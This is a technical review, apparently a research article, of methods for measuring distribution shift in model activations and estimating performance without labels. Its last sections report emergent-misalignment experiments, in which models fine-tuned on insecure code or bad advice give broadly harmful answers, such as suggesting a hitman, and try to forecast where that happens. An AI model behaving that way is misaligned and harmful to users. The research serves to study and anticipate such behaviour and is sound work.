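Let x be the model's activations on a training input and y its activations on a deployment input. The training activations have centroid c and covariance matrix Σ, and the deployment activations have centroid c′ and covariance matrix Σ′. The covariance matrices describe how much each activation varies and how the activations vary together.

The toy case used the simplest distance, which compares only the centroids:

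centroid cosine distance = 1 − (c·c′) / (‖c‖ ‖c′‖)

Cosine distance between centroids ignores both the length of the activations and how the inputs spread around the centroids. Ignoring length can change the result. Li and colleagues found that the activations of Gemma-3-27B at one layer had an average length of about 62,000 and pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities between 0.95 and 0.99. Straight-line distance therefore depended almost entirely on length. After the model was trained on insecure code, prompts farther from the training data drew less harmful answers by cosine distance but more harmful ones by straight-line distance. This reversal did not occur when the researchers trained the same model on bad medical advice.

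Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input lies from the training centroid relative to the spread of the training data:

Mahalanobis distance = √((y − c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − c))

If the training activations have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, Mahalanobis distance counts a deviation of 5 as half a unit in the first direction and five units in the second. It can therefore detect an input that is unusual in a way that barely changes its cosine similarity to the training data. However, it treats the training data as a single cluster, and it requires inverting the covariance matrix Σ, which is possible only if there are more training examples than activations per example. When each example has several thousand activations, researchers often have to simplify Σ.

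Nearest-neighbor distance does not assume a single cloud. It is the distance from each deployment input to the closest training input, averaged over the deployment inputs:

nearest-neighbor distance = average over y of (minimum over x of ‖y − x‖)

Suppose a training set has two prompts, one about drugs at (6, 0) and one about surgery at (0, 6), so its centroid is (3, 3). One deployment context lies at (4, 4) and another at (6, 1).

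| Context | Centroid cosine distance | Nearest-neighbor distance |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 0 | √(2² + 4²) = 4.47 |
| (6, 1) | 1 − 21/25.8 = 0.19 | 1 |

By centroid cosine, (4, 4) is as close as possible to the training data, although no training prompt is near it. By nearest neighbor, (6, 1) is much closer. For the simple readout described earlier, with residuals of 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, training raises the score by 0.48 at (4, 4) and by 0.42 at (6, 1), so centroid cosine ranks the two points correctly. If later layers process drug and surgery questions separately, the nearest neighbor may be the better guide. Its weakness is that it depends on the size of the training set, since adding examples can reduce the distance to the closest one but never increase it.

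Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares whole distributions. It uses a kernel k(a, b), a function that is large when two inputs are similar:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²) is the average kernel similarity between pairs of training inputs, plus the average between pairs of deployment inputs, minus twice the average between mixed pairs. If the kernel is the inner product, MMD² is the squared distance between the two centroids. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) uses the kernel exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ), which with enough samples can detect any difference between the distributions, and sets σ to the median distance between points. If σ is far too small, the kernel treats each input as similar only to itself, and if it is far too large, MMD² depends almost entirely on the centroids.

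The Fréchet distance compares means and covariances:

Fréchet distance² = ‖c − c′‖² + trace(Σ + Σ′ − 2(ΣΣ′)^½)

The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single activation per input, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Unlike centroid cosine, the Fréchet distance increases when a context has the same mean as the training data but a wider spread. It doesn't reflect differences in shape if the mean and spread are the same. For example, the Fréchet distance is zero between a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and a set with half its values at −1 and half at 1.

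The proxy A-distance comes from the error of a classifier trained to tell the two sets apart, so it is near its maximum for any context that is easy to separate from the training data. It also depends on the kind of classifier, since a linear one fails to separate two sets that differ only in spread. But the classifier identifies the inputs most typical of the new context, which a tester can then read.

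Principal subspaces are the directions in which a set of activations varies most. If the columns of U hold the top k directions for the training data and those of V the top k for the deployment context, then

subspace overlap = ‖UᵀV‖² / k

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. The overlap is 1 if the two subspaces coincide and 0 if they are at right angles, and one minus the overlap serves as a distance. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) applies this kind of overlap to a model's weights. For contexts, it shows whether the activations vary along the same directions, but it ignores where the centroids lie and how much variance each direction has.

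The last distance uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a few active features out of many, each meant to stand for one concept. If feature j is active on a share pⱼ of training inputs and qⱼ of deployment inputs, one possible distance is

feature distance = 1 − Σ min(pⱼ, qⱼ) / Σ max(pⱼ, qⱼ)

Measuring the distance with an autoencoder's features lets the developer look up which features account for it. If most of the distance comes from a feature for Swahili text and none from features for dangerous requests, the developer might give the distance less weight. But the distance leaves out anything the autoencoder fails to reproduce, and the labels that people give to features can be wrong.

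### Testing whether the inputs have shifted

Even two random halves of the same dataset lie some distance apart. A two-sample test checks whether a measured distance is larger than chance would produce. The tester pools the training and deployment inputs, splits them at random into two new sets, computes the distance between them, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5 percent of the random splits give a distance as large as the original one, the tester usually concludes that the training and deployment inputs come from different distributions.

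A test's power, which is its chance of detecting a real difference, grows with the number of samples. If the mean of a single activation differs between the two contexts by a tenth of a standard deviation, about 1,570 inputs from each context give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A difference of a hundredth of a standard deviation requires about 157,000 from each. No deployment context matches the training data exactly, so with enough inputs the test will detect a difference in every one. Statistical significance therefore can't replace the distance itself for ranking contexts.

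Rabanser and colleagues compared tests of this kind on image classifiers. They altered two standard datasets of small images in ten ways, for example by adding noise, rotating the images or removing examples of one class, and counted how often each method detected the change. The best method tested the classifier's output probabilities one by one, with a correction for the number of tests. It detected 19 percent of the shifts from 10 images, 47 percent from 100 and 79 percent from 10,000. A classifier trained to tell the original and altered sets apart detected 1, 21 and 67 percent at the same sample sizes. With 100 images, the best method detected 82 percent of large shifts and 14 percent of small ones.

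The output probabilities probably did well because there are only ten, one per class, which leaves less noise than thousands of pixels. Changing the representation can change the result on the same data, as *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) also points out. In a language model, a shift detected at one layer may go undetected at another.

Recent work applies these tests to language models, mostly for monitoring. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) uses MMD to catch people who send a model large numbers of queries to copy it. Each query looks plausible on its own, so the detector compares a whole window of traffic with normal traffic. It uses text embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model computes to represent meaning. Two other methods use a language model's own activations to detect hallucinations,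 or made-up content. *MMD-Flagger* (2025) does this with MMD. Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026), in *ASK-NN*, pool the activations of the prompt and the response and count how many prompt tokens have another prompt token as their nearest neighbor. An unusually high count means the response's activations have moved away from the prompt's. Their test accounts for large differences in size between the two sets, such as those between a short deployment sample and a large training set.

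A significant result means that the inputs differ, but the model may still behave the same on both sets. Rabanser and colleagues detected some shifts that didn't reduce accuracy. The size of a shift can also be a poor guide to its effect on performance. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) split real chatbot prompts by user group and by location. They fine-tuned some models on data from one group or location and others on data from a second, then compared them on prompts from the second. On a similarity score computed from text embeddings, random splits averaged 0.96, user groups 0.61 and locations 0.05. The measured shift was therefore much larger across locations than across user groups, but the models trained on the first group or location lost about the same share of comparisons in both cases (88 percent across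 locations and 87 percent across user groups). The score doesn't use the models' own activations, which might have predicted performance better.

### Comparing two models on the same data

All the distances so far compare two sets of inputs in one model. A large literature on "representational similarity" compares two models on the same inputs, for instance to see whether networks trained from different random starting weights learn similar things. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys this literature. The third activation in one network usually has nothing to do with the third in another, so the difference between the two networks' centroids is meaningless. The measures avoid this problem by matching the activations input by input. They therefore can't compare English training prompts with an unrelated set of Swahili prompts, but they can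 measure how much fine-tuning changed a model's activations on the Swahili prompts.

Let the matrices A and B hold the two models' activations, with one column per input and one row per activation, after subtracting each row's mean. Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, is high when inputs that are similar to each other in one model are also similar in the other. Its linear version is

CKA = ‖ABᵀ‖² / (‖AAᵀ‖ × ‖BBᵀ‖)

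where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Canonical correlation analysis, or CCA, looks for a weighted sum of activations in each model such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across inputs. It then looks for further pairs of sums, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. The orthogonal Procrustes distance rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap:

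Procrustes distance² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2‖ABᵀ‖*

where ‖·‖* is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which are its stretching factors along perpendicular directions.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested whether these measures are sensitive to changes that affect what a network can do and insensitive to changes that don't. They compared pairs of BERT language models that differed only in their random seed. A weighted version of CCA gave a larger distance between the two models' layer 7s than between one model's layer 7 and any other layer of that model, so changing the seed had more effect than even a large change in depth. CCA is prone to this because stretching or shrinking a direction doesn't affect it, so faint and noisy directions can count heavily.

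CKA has the opposite weakness, because the directions with the most variance dominate it. Ding and colleagues deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, until the distance from the original exceeded the distance between models trained with different random seeds. This required deleting about 55 percent of the components for weighted CCA, about 85 percent for Procrustes distance and 97 percent for CKA, which was insensitive to changes in all but about the top ten. With 97 percent deleted, the accuracy of a simple sentiment classifier trained on the activations had fallen from 80 to 63 percent, where guessing gives 50.

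They also tested whether the distance between two models, measured on ordinary inputs, predicts how differently the models perform on unfamiliar ones. For 100 BERT models fine-tuned with different seeds, the rank correlation between distance and difference in accuracy on misleading sentence pairs was 0.46 for CKA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.57 for weighted CCA. They then made the test harder by using models that also differed in their pretraining seeds. For accuracy on numerical reasoning, the correlations fell to 0.12, 0.07 and 0.03, and in most layers they were no better than chance. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little among these models, or that the two sources of randomness are hard to account for together.

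The measured similarity also depends on the inputs used for the comparison. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) computed CKA between 64 vision models on 23 image datasets and found that the similarity of two models could change considerably from one dataset to another. Models with similar activations tended to have similar accuracy on single-domain datasets, but this relationship was consistently weak on specialized datasets.

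Some researchers test directly whether one network can use another's activations, rather than using geometric measures. In model stitching, they feed the output of one network's early layers into another's later layers through a small trained connection and check whether the combination still works. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) point out in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* that this can succeed even when the two networks rely on different visual cues. They instead train the connection on artificial images that produce almost the same activations in the first network as real images do. These images lack the cues that the first network ignores, so the measured similarity drops if the second network relies on them.

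## How well can accuracy in a new setting be estimated without labels?

Researchers tried to predict performance from activation distances in classifiers long before they tried it in language models. This work is part of label-free accuracy estimation, which predicts how accurate a classifier will be on new, unlabeled data. Some methods measure the distance between the old and new data, and others use the classifier's outputs, such as its confidence. Most of the results date from 2020 to 2024 and concern image classifiers far smaller than current language models, so they are historical background. They are still useful because several studies compared distances with output signals on the same data. An impossibility proof by Garg and colleagues implies that every method fails on some kind of shift between the old and new data.

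### Fitting a line from distance to accuracy

Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, used the Fréchet distance between the activations on the training data and those on the new data. They took the activations, usually called features in this literature, from the classifier's next-to-last layer. To learn how distance relates to accuracy, they needed many datasets on which they knew the accuracy, so they made thousands from a single labeled one. For each, they pasted the objects onto a new background and applied three of six alterations, such as rotation or a change of color. The labels stayed valid, so they could compute the classifier's accuracy on every altered set and fit a straight line:

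forecast accuracy = a + b × Fréchet distance

On the altered sets, the Spearman correlation between distance and accuracy was about −0.91 for both handwritten digits and photographs. The line relating distance to accuracy was then used to forecast accuracy on real datasets, and was compared with a simpler forecast, the share of predictions made with confidence above 0.7.

| Test set | True accuracy | Forecast from distance | Share with confidence above 0.7 |
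|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (digits) | 25.5% | 26.3% | 10.1% |
| USPS (digits) | 64.1% | 50.1% | 43.6% |
| Pascal (photographs) | 86.1% | 83.9% | 88.3% |
| Caltech (photographs) | 93.4% | 79.8% | 93.3% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 88.8% | 83.2% | 90.2% |

Distance predicted accuracy better than confidence did for digits, but worse for photographs. The Caltech result is a false alarm, since the distance is large but the classifier does very well. The Caltech photographs have plain backgrounds, which make the objects easy to recognize but are unlike the cluttered scenes in the training data.

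A small neural network that received the means, covariances and distance predicted accuracies of 89.4 percent on Caltech and 64.1 percent on USPS. It needed many more altered datasets than the straight-line fit, which worked reasonably well with 50. Deng and Zheng warn that both methods will still produce an estimate, but an incorrect one, if the new data contain entirely different classes.

The confidence forecast depends heavily on its threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 increased the typical error on photographs from 1.5 to 7.0 percentage points. Nobody can choose the best threshold for a new dataset without labels from that dataset.

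### Three forecasts from confidence

A classifier assigns a probability to each class, and its confidence is the highest of these. Suppose a classifier is right on seven of ten held-out examples from its training domain. These are its confidence scores on those ten and on ten unlabeled examples from a new domain (all invented):

| Domain | Confidence scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.58, 0.51 | 0.80 |
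| New | 0.98, 0.93, 0.86, 0.79, 0.72, 0.69, 0.64, 0.60, 0.55, 0.47 | 0.72 |

The simplest forecast of the classifier's accuracy in the new domain is its average confidence there, 72 percent. But the classifier is overconfident, since in the training domain its confidence averages 80 percent and its accuracy is 70 percent.

In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) proposed the difference of confidences, which is a model's average confidence in the training domain minus its average confidence in the new one. Subtracting this difference from the known accuracy in the training domain gives a forecast for the new one. For example, if the known accuracy is 70 percent and the difference is 8 points, the forecast is 62 percent. In another version, they use labeled datasets to fit a line that converts the difference into a drop in accuracy.

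Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence, which sets the threshold so that the share of training-domain examples scoring above it equals the classifier's accuracy in that domain. The classifier got seven of the ten training-domain examples right, so seven of the ten scores must be above the threshold, though not necessarily the scores of those same seven examples. Any threshold between 0.66 and 0.74 meets this condition, and we use 0.70. In the new domain, five of the ten scores are above 0.70, so the forecast accuracy is 50 percent.

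On real data, the threshold rule was usually the most accurate of the three methods. Garg and colleagues compared them after a standard recalibration of the confidence scores, using the version of the difference of confidences that needs no fitted line. On new versions of the ImageNet photo collection, the average error was 0.8 points for the threshold rule, 5.8 for the difference of confidences and 6.0 for average confidence. For a small language model fine-tuned to classify text, the errors, in the same order, were 1.6, 2.3 and 2.4 points on ratings of Amazon reviews by new users, and 7.1, 11.0 and 11.0 points on online comments.

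All three methods did worse when the new data contained kinds of animals or objects that were absent from training. In one set of tests, the classifier learned broad categories from some kinds and then had to classify other kinds in the same categories. The threshold rule's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 4 to 10 points on familiar kinds and 7 to 18 points on new ones. Estimates from the difference of confidences were off by 21 to 29 points on new kinds. These tests are probably the closest parallel to using a language model in a language or with tools that its fine-tuning data did not include.

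Garg and colleagues explain part of this with a classifier that relies on one genuine feature and one misleading cue. The same threshold still gives the right accuracy if the cue becomes more or less reliable in the new domain, but the estimate can be too high if the range of the genuine feature shrinks. In the tests described earlier, Rosenfeld and Garg also found that standard estimators mostly overestimated accuracy, which gives developers false reassurance.

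### Agreement between several models

Another approach uses several models. When researchers plot many classifiers' accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on new data, the points often lie close to a line, a pattern called accuracy-on-the-line. Finding the line normally requires labels for the new data. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that the rate at which pairs of neural networks agree with each other follows nearly the same line. Agreement can be measured without labels, so researchers can use it to estimate the line.

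One method measures how often each pair of models gives the same answer, on the familiar data and on the new data. It converts each rate to a probit, the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left, so 95 percent becomes 1.64. It then fits a line relating the probits on the new data to those on the familiar data, and applies that line to each model's known accuracy on the familiar data to estimate its accuracy on the new data.

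For CIFAR-10.1, a re-creation of the CIFAR-10 image dataset, the agreement line had a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. An accuracy of 95 percent on the original data is 1.64 on the line's scale, so the line gives 0.857 × 1.64 − 0.205 = 1.20, or 89 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10.1. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 88 percent.

A refined version of the method had average errors between 0.3 and 2.1 points on seven of the eight shifts where accuracy was close to a line. It did worse on tissue images from other hospitals and wildlife photographs from other cameras, with errors of about 5 points. Other methods often did poorly there too. On the tissue images, average thresholded confidence had an error of 11.9 points and the difference of confidences had an error of 13.6.

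In both failures, the agreement rates were also scattered around the line, which explained only 23 percent of their variation for the tissue images and 42 percent for the wildlife photographs. A developer can therefore detect the problem without labels before relying on the forecast. Baek and colleagues point out that the other methods don't allow this check.

The models can also be snapshots of one network saved during training. When Baek and colleagues used such snapshots, the errors were 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on a re-creation of ImageNet. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) extended the approach to large pretrained models. Language models that started from different pretrained versions and were then trained on question answering fell on one accuracy line, and their agreement closely matched it. For models fine-tuned to classify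 images, the method did slightly worse than the difference of confidences on corrupted ImageNet photographs, with a relative error of 14 to 15 percent compared with 13 percent.

Models can also agree because they make the same mistake. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, train a group of models to catch the original model's errors. Where the group disagrees with the original, the method counts the original's answer as wrong, assigns a different label and retrains the group with these labels. Repeating this exposes more errors. On the wildlife photographs, one version of the method reduced the estimation error by at least 70 percent compared with existing methods. The method also identifies which inputs the model probably got wrong, so a developer can check those by hand.

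### Gradients and output norms

*Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that a model that does badly on new data would need a large update to fit it. Its score, GdScore, measures the size of that update without changing the model. Xie and colleagues label each input with the model's own prediction if the confidence is above 0.5, and with a random label otherwise. GdScore is the size of the resulting average gradient for the last layer's weights.

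As in the simple readout described earlier, each input's gradient is its activations multiplied by its residual, so the score combines activations with outputs.

They report R², the share of the variation in accuracy across test sets that a straight line explains. It was above 0.94 on average for images with artificial corruptions such as noise and blur, but only 0.61 for Office-31, a set of photographs of office objects from different sources. R² on Office-31 also depended on the confidence cutoff. For one network, raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 lowered R² from 0.67 to 0.11.

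*MaNo* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, addresses overconfidence. A classifier exponentiates its raw score for each class and rescales the results into probabilities. The exponential magnifies errors in the raw scores. When the model's predictions on a dataset seem uncertain, MaNo therefore replaces the exponential of a raw score q with 1 + q + q²/2, which grows more slowly. It then averages the fourth powers of the resulting probabilities and takes the fourth root. The result is high when the model puts most of the probability on one class.

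The correction made a large difference on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. For one network, MaNo explained 83 percent of the variation in accuracy, compared with 54 percent when it used the ordinary exponential. For another, MaNo explained 92 percent, compared with 7 percent for average confidence.

### Did distances or output signals do better?

Xie and colleagues compared the Fréchet distance with output signals on 12 datasets, using three networks. Averaging their results within each kind of shift gives these values of R²:

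| Shift | Fréchet distance | Average confidence | Average thresholded confidence | MaNo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial corruptions | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| New kinds within known categories | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Natural shifts | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.91 |

Distance and average confidence estimated accuracy about equally well, and each was ahead on six of the 12 datasets. MaNo beat the Fréchet distance on all 12, and GdScore beat the Fréchet distance on all 11 datasets in GdScore's own comparison. The best output-based scores were therefore clearly better than distance, but the simple ones were not.

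An R² of this kind measures how well a line fits the same datasets it was fitted to. But a developer has to fit the line on some contexts and use it on others. Guillory and colleagues tested this on 12 ImageNet classifiers by fitting the line on one kind of shift and measuring the average error of the predicted accuracy, in percentage points, on another.

| Fitted on | Tested on | Fréchet distance | Centroid distance | Domain classifier | Difference of confidences |
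|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruptions | Other corruptions | 3.8 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 3.9 |
| Corruptions | Natural shifts | 11.3 | 10.4 | 33.5 | 5.0 |
| Natural shifts | Corruptions | 4.5 | 6.0 | 13.4 | 9.6 |
| Natural shifts | Adversarial photographs | 69.1 | 72.4 | 73.4 | 29.2 |

The natural shifts include sketches, artistic renditions and video frames. The centroid distance column shows what Guillory and colleagues call maximum mean discrepancy. They calculate it as the straight-line distance between the two mean activations, so it is the measure most similar to those used on language models. The domain classifier column uses the proxy A-distance.

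Distances worked as well as confidence when the new corruptions resembled the old ones. When the line was fitted on corruptions and applied to natural shifts, the two best distances had about twice the error of the difference of confidences. They were also slightly worse than average confidence, which had an error of about 9 points and needs no fitting. The domain classifier did worse than assuming no change in accuracy, which gives an error of 23 points.

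The difference of confidences was not always the better predictor. When the line was fitted on natural shifts and tested on corruptions, the Fréchet distance had less than half its error. No method worked well on the adversarial photographs, which were chosen because a classifier got them wrong.

Across natural shifts, the domain classifier's distances correlated more strongly with the drop in accuracy than the Fréchet or centroid distances did, but its forecasts were the worst. The correlation was calculated from the true accuracies on those shifts, while the forecasts used lines fitted to corruptions. A stronger correlation therefore doesn't guarantee better forecasts on a new kind of shift. The correlations reported for language models need the same test, which would mean fitting the line on one kind of context, such as topics, and checking its forecasts on another, such as languages.

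Outputs probably predicted accuracy better than distance did because distance, unlike confidence, also counts differences that have no effect on the answer. But confidence is of little use when the model is confidently wrong, as on the adversarial photographs. Distance may then at least indicate that the inputs are unusual.

### Language models that write free text

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes, so its confidence is easy to define. Confidence is harder to define for a language model, which can give the same answer in many different wordings, so the probability of that answer is divided among them. Longer answers also tend to have lower probabilities, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Evaluators often avoid using confidence by having another language model grade the model's answers, which *Evaluating multiple models using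 labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) describes as a standard approach. This requires no human labels, but evaluators still have to generate and grade the answers.

Recent work on confidence in free text is mostly about predicting whether a particular answer is right, not how accurate the model is on a whole dataset. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tested eight label-free measures on Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2. The probability of the whole answer was the best on average for short answers, but all eight measures were close to chance for long ones. The methods that worked on classifiers depend on confidence being lower for wrong answers, so they would have little signal to use on long answers.

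The same study trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict whether an answer is right. Probes on the middle layers generalized better to new kinds of data than probes on the last layer. Training the probes on two or four times as much data did not consistently improve their results on new kinds of data. The finding about layers suggests that a developer who measures activations should try the middle layers, though it comes from probes trained on labeled answers, not from distances between activations.

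The result for short answers is more like the one for classifiers. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) compared the average log-probability of the answer's tokens with estimators trained to predict success from an embedding of the question. The log-probability did at least as well on familiar questions and much better when the mix of questions changed. The paper attributes this to the trained estimators learning which regions of the embedding space contain easy questions, a pattern that doesn't carry over. A line fitted to predict accuracy from distance could fail in the same way.

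Output signals can also become less reliable in new settings. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) adjusts a reasoning model's confidence using agreement between answers instead of labels, then tests the result on other languages and subjects. Across languages, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.14 for raw token probabilities and 0.08 for the version with a learned first stage. But another version, which starts from token probabilities, did worse than the raw probabilities when the type of mathematics changed. The relationship between token probability and agreement apparently differs between datasets.

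Seegmiller and Preum's results showed that comparing the prompts alone is not a reliable substitute for these signals. The model may also fail to represent some differences between settings. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) argues that converting text into a limited set of numbers discards information that a human reader would notice. If that information affects the right answer and changes between training and deployment, methods that account only for the observable part of the shift will miss its effect. This applies to activations as much as to outputs.

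### Behaviors that have no right answer

A disposition such as refusal has no accuracy to estimate, which removes some of the difficulties, including overconfidence. A classifier that is 80 percent confident may be right only 60 percent of the time. But if a language model gives 80 percent probability to openings that begin a refusal, and its answers are sampled directly from its probabilities, it will open with a refusal 80 percent of the time.

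A developer could therefore estimate how often the model starts to refuse by running one pass over each prompt, without generating answers. This takes about as much compute as recording the activations. To be worth using, a distance-based forecast of refusal should at least do better than this estimate.

The alternative works only for behavior that shows in the first few words. A model can open with a refusal and then comply, as GPT-5.2 often did through its tool calls in *Mind the GAP*. Flattery or a harmful action late in a long task may not show in the opening. Forecasts based on activations have the most to add in these cases, because activations might contain earlier signs of the behavior.

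A developer could also adapt the threshold rule to forecast how often a model will refuse in a new context. They would choose a score, such as the activations' position along a direction associated with refusal, and set the threshold so that the share of training prompts above it matches the measured refusal rate. The forecast would be the share of prompts above that threshold in the new context. This assumes that the model starts refusing at the same score in both contexts, which the developer would have to check by measuring refusal in a few new contexts.

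Agreement between models can be used to estimate accuracy without labels, but it is less useful for dispositions such as refusal, which a developer can measure without knowing the right answers. The developer can directly compare several models' refusal rates in two contexts, and forecasts from measured behavior use a line fitted to such rates.

The Caltech error can occur here too. A context can be far from the training data for a reason unrelated to the behavior, such as an unusual format, and the model may still refuse there just as reliably. If some of the calibration contexts use that format, the developer can find this out before spending the testing budget on the other contexts.

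## Does distance from the training data forecast where a fine-tuned behavior appears?

For language models, the most direct evidence comes from experiments on emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as suggesting a hitman to a user who had had enough of her husband. On eight selected questions, 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50 percent.

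Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to use in teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the intent suggested by the training examples matters more than the code itself.

Even in these experiments, the misalignment was stronger on questions that resembled the training data. The insecure-code model gave misaligned answers more often when the researchers asked it to answer as a Python string or in the JSON data format. They also trained GPT-4o on number sequences written by a model that was instructed to be evil, and the trained model gave the most misaligned answers when the questions used the format of the training examples. The researchers varied the resemblance by hand, whereas Li and colleagues measured it from activations.

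### The distance experiment

Li and colleagues used six chat models from the Qwen, Gemma and Olmo families, with 14 to 32 billion parameters. Their four training sets, of about 5,000 to 6,000 examples each, were the insecure code and bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. They trained 12 combinations of model and dataset, with four on code, four on medicine, and two each on finance and sports.

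To get test prompts, the researchers drew 2,000 user prompts at random from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Many such prompts give a model no opportunity to answer harmfully, so the researchers had a small model answer each one under a system prompt that told it to be evil. They kept the 822 prompts whose answers GPT-5.4 scored above 50 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 100.

Li and colleagues measured the cosine distance between each prompt's activations at its last token and the centroid of the training prompts' activations, using the model before the harmful fine-tuning. Each fine-tuned model then answered every prompt once, and GPT-5.4 scored the answers. The researchers sorted the prompts by distance, split them into about 42 groups of up to 20, and compared each group's distance with its average harmfulness.

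The Spearman correlation averaged −0.73 over the 12 settings. It averaged −0.07 for the same models without the harmful training, so the stronger correlation is not explained by prompts near the training data already getting harmful answers.

Filtering the prompts doesn't explain the result either. On all 2,000 prompts, the four models trained on insecure code had correlations between −0.64 and −0.86. The pattern also appeared in two open-weight OpenAI models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. It was weaker when GPT-OSS-120B was trained on insecure code, possibly because that model gave few harmful answers.

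### How strong is the relationship?

Each point averages up to 20 prompts, so the correlation for single prompts is probably much weaker. If prompts scatter independently around a straight trend, averaging 20 prompts divides the variance of the scatter by 20. A correlation of −0.73 across groups would then correspond to about −0.23 across single prompts. Ranking by distance would put about 76 percent of pairs of groups in the right order, but only about 57 percent of pairs of single prompts.

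Developers mostly want forecasts for contexts, which are groups of prompts that share a language, a topic or a set of tools. This experiment grouped prompts only by their distance from the training data, so other differences between prompts largely average out. In a real context, any effect the shared feature has on the model's behavior remains in the average. The correlation across real contexts could therefore be well below 0.73, and this experiment doesn't measure it.

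The reported correlations also come from the best layer in each setting. Many other layers gave similar results, but the best layer differed between models. For the models trained on insecure code, Li and colleagues used layer 20 in Olmo, 24 in Qwen2.5-Coder, 38 in Qwen3.5 and 39 in Gemma, so a developer with a new model has no standard layer to use.

The harmfulness scores are noisy. When the researchers scored 200 answers by hand, their scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.60 with GPT-5.4's. GPT-5.4 agreed about as well with two other grading models on 1,000 answers. Random grading errors weaken a correlation, so they are no reason to doubt that one exists. But if the grader consistently scored answers to some kinds of prompts too high, and those prompts also lay close to the training data, it could create a false correlation.

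A more serious problem is that, in eight of the 12 settings, distance may partly measure how much room a prompt leaves for harm. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score how open-ended each prompt was. A request for advice, for example, is more open-ended than a request to translate a sentence. The eight settings use medical, financial and sports data, and in them the more open-ended prompts lay closer to the training examples, which are themselves requests for advice. The researchers don't report the correlation among equally open-ended prompts, which would show how much distance adds beyond open-endedness.

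Insecure code is the better test because distance from it did not correlate strongly with open-endedness. That distance still correlated strongly with harmfulness, so open-endedness can't fully explain the result.

### Changing the format of the training data

The open-endedness result led Li and colleagues to ask whether the format of the training data matters apart from its content. They rewrote bad medical advice as coding tasks, for example turning a dangerous answer about donating blood into a short function containing the same rule. They did the same with another dataset that causes emergent misalignment, which expresses unpopular tastes such as a fondness for badly tuned recorders. They also rewrote insecure code as requests for advice.

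Changing the format reduced misalignment in every model and dataset they tested, by 52.5 percent on average. This is almost certainly a relative decrease, since few of these fine-tuned models give misaligned answers half the time. They conclude that training on advice, which is closer to the test questions, causes more misalignment than training on code.

This fits the results of Betley and colleagues, who changed the questions instead of the training data. In both cases, misalignment was stronger when the training data and the questions had the same format. Qwen2.5-32B's activations for the three advice datasets are also close to each other and far from its activations for the data in code format.

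However, the rewriting may have changed more than the distance. A function that returns a sentence of bad advice is a less obvious example of harming someone than the same sentence addressed to a patient, so the model may have learned a weaker lesson. The experiment also compares only two formats, so it doesn't test whether a larger change in distance brings a larger drop in misalignment.

### What the prompt alone predicts

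If distance from the training data matters, it should improve on predictions made from the prompt alone. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) show in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that one can predict a lot from the prompt alone. They fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on risky financial advice or insecure code, and sampled 50 or 100 answers to each of several hundred test prompts. They then tried to predict the average harmlessness score for each prompt from the model's activations on that prompt before fine-tuning.

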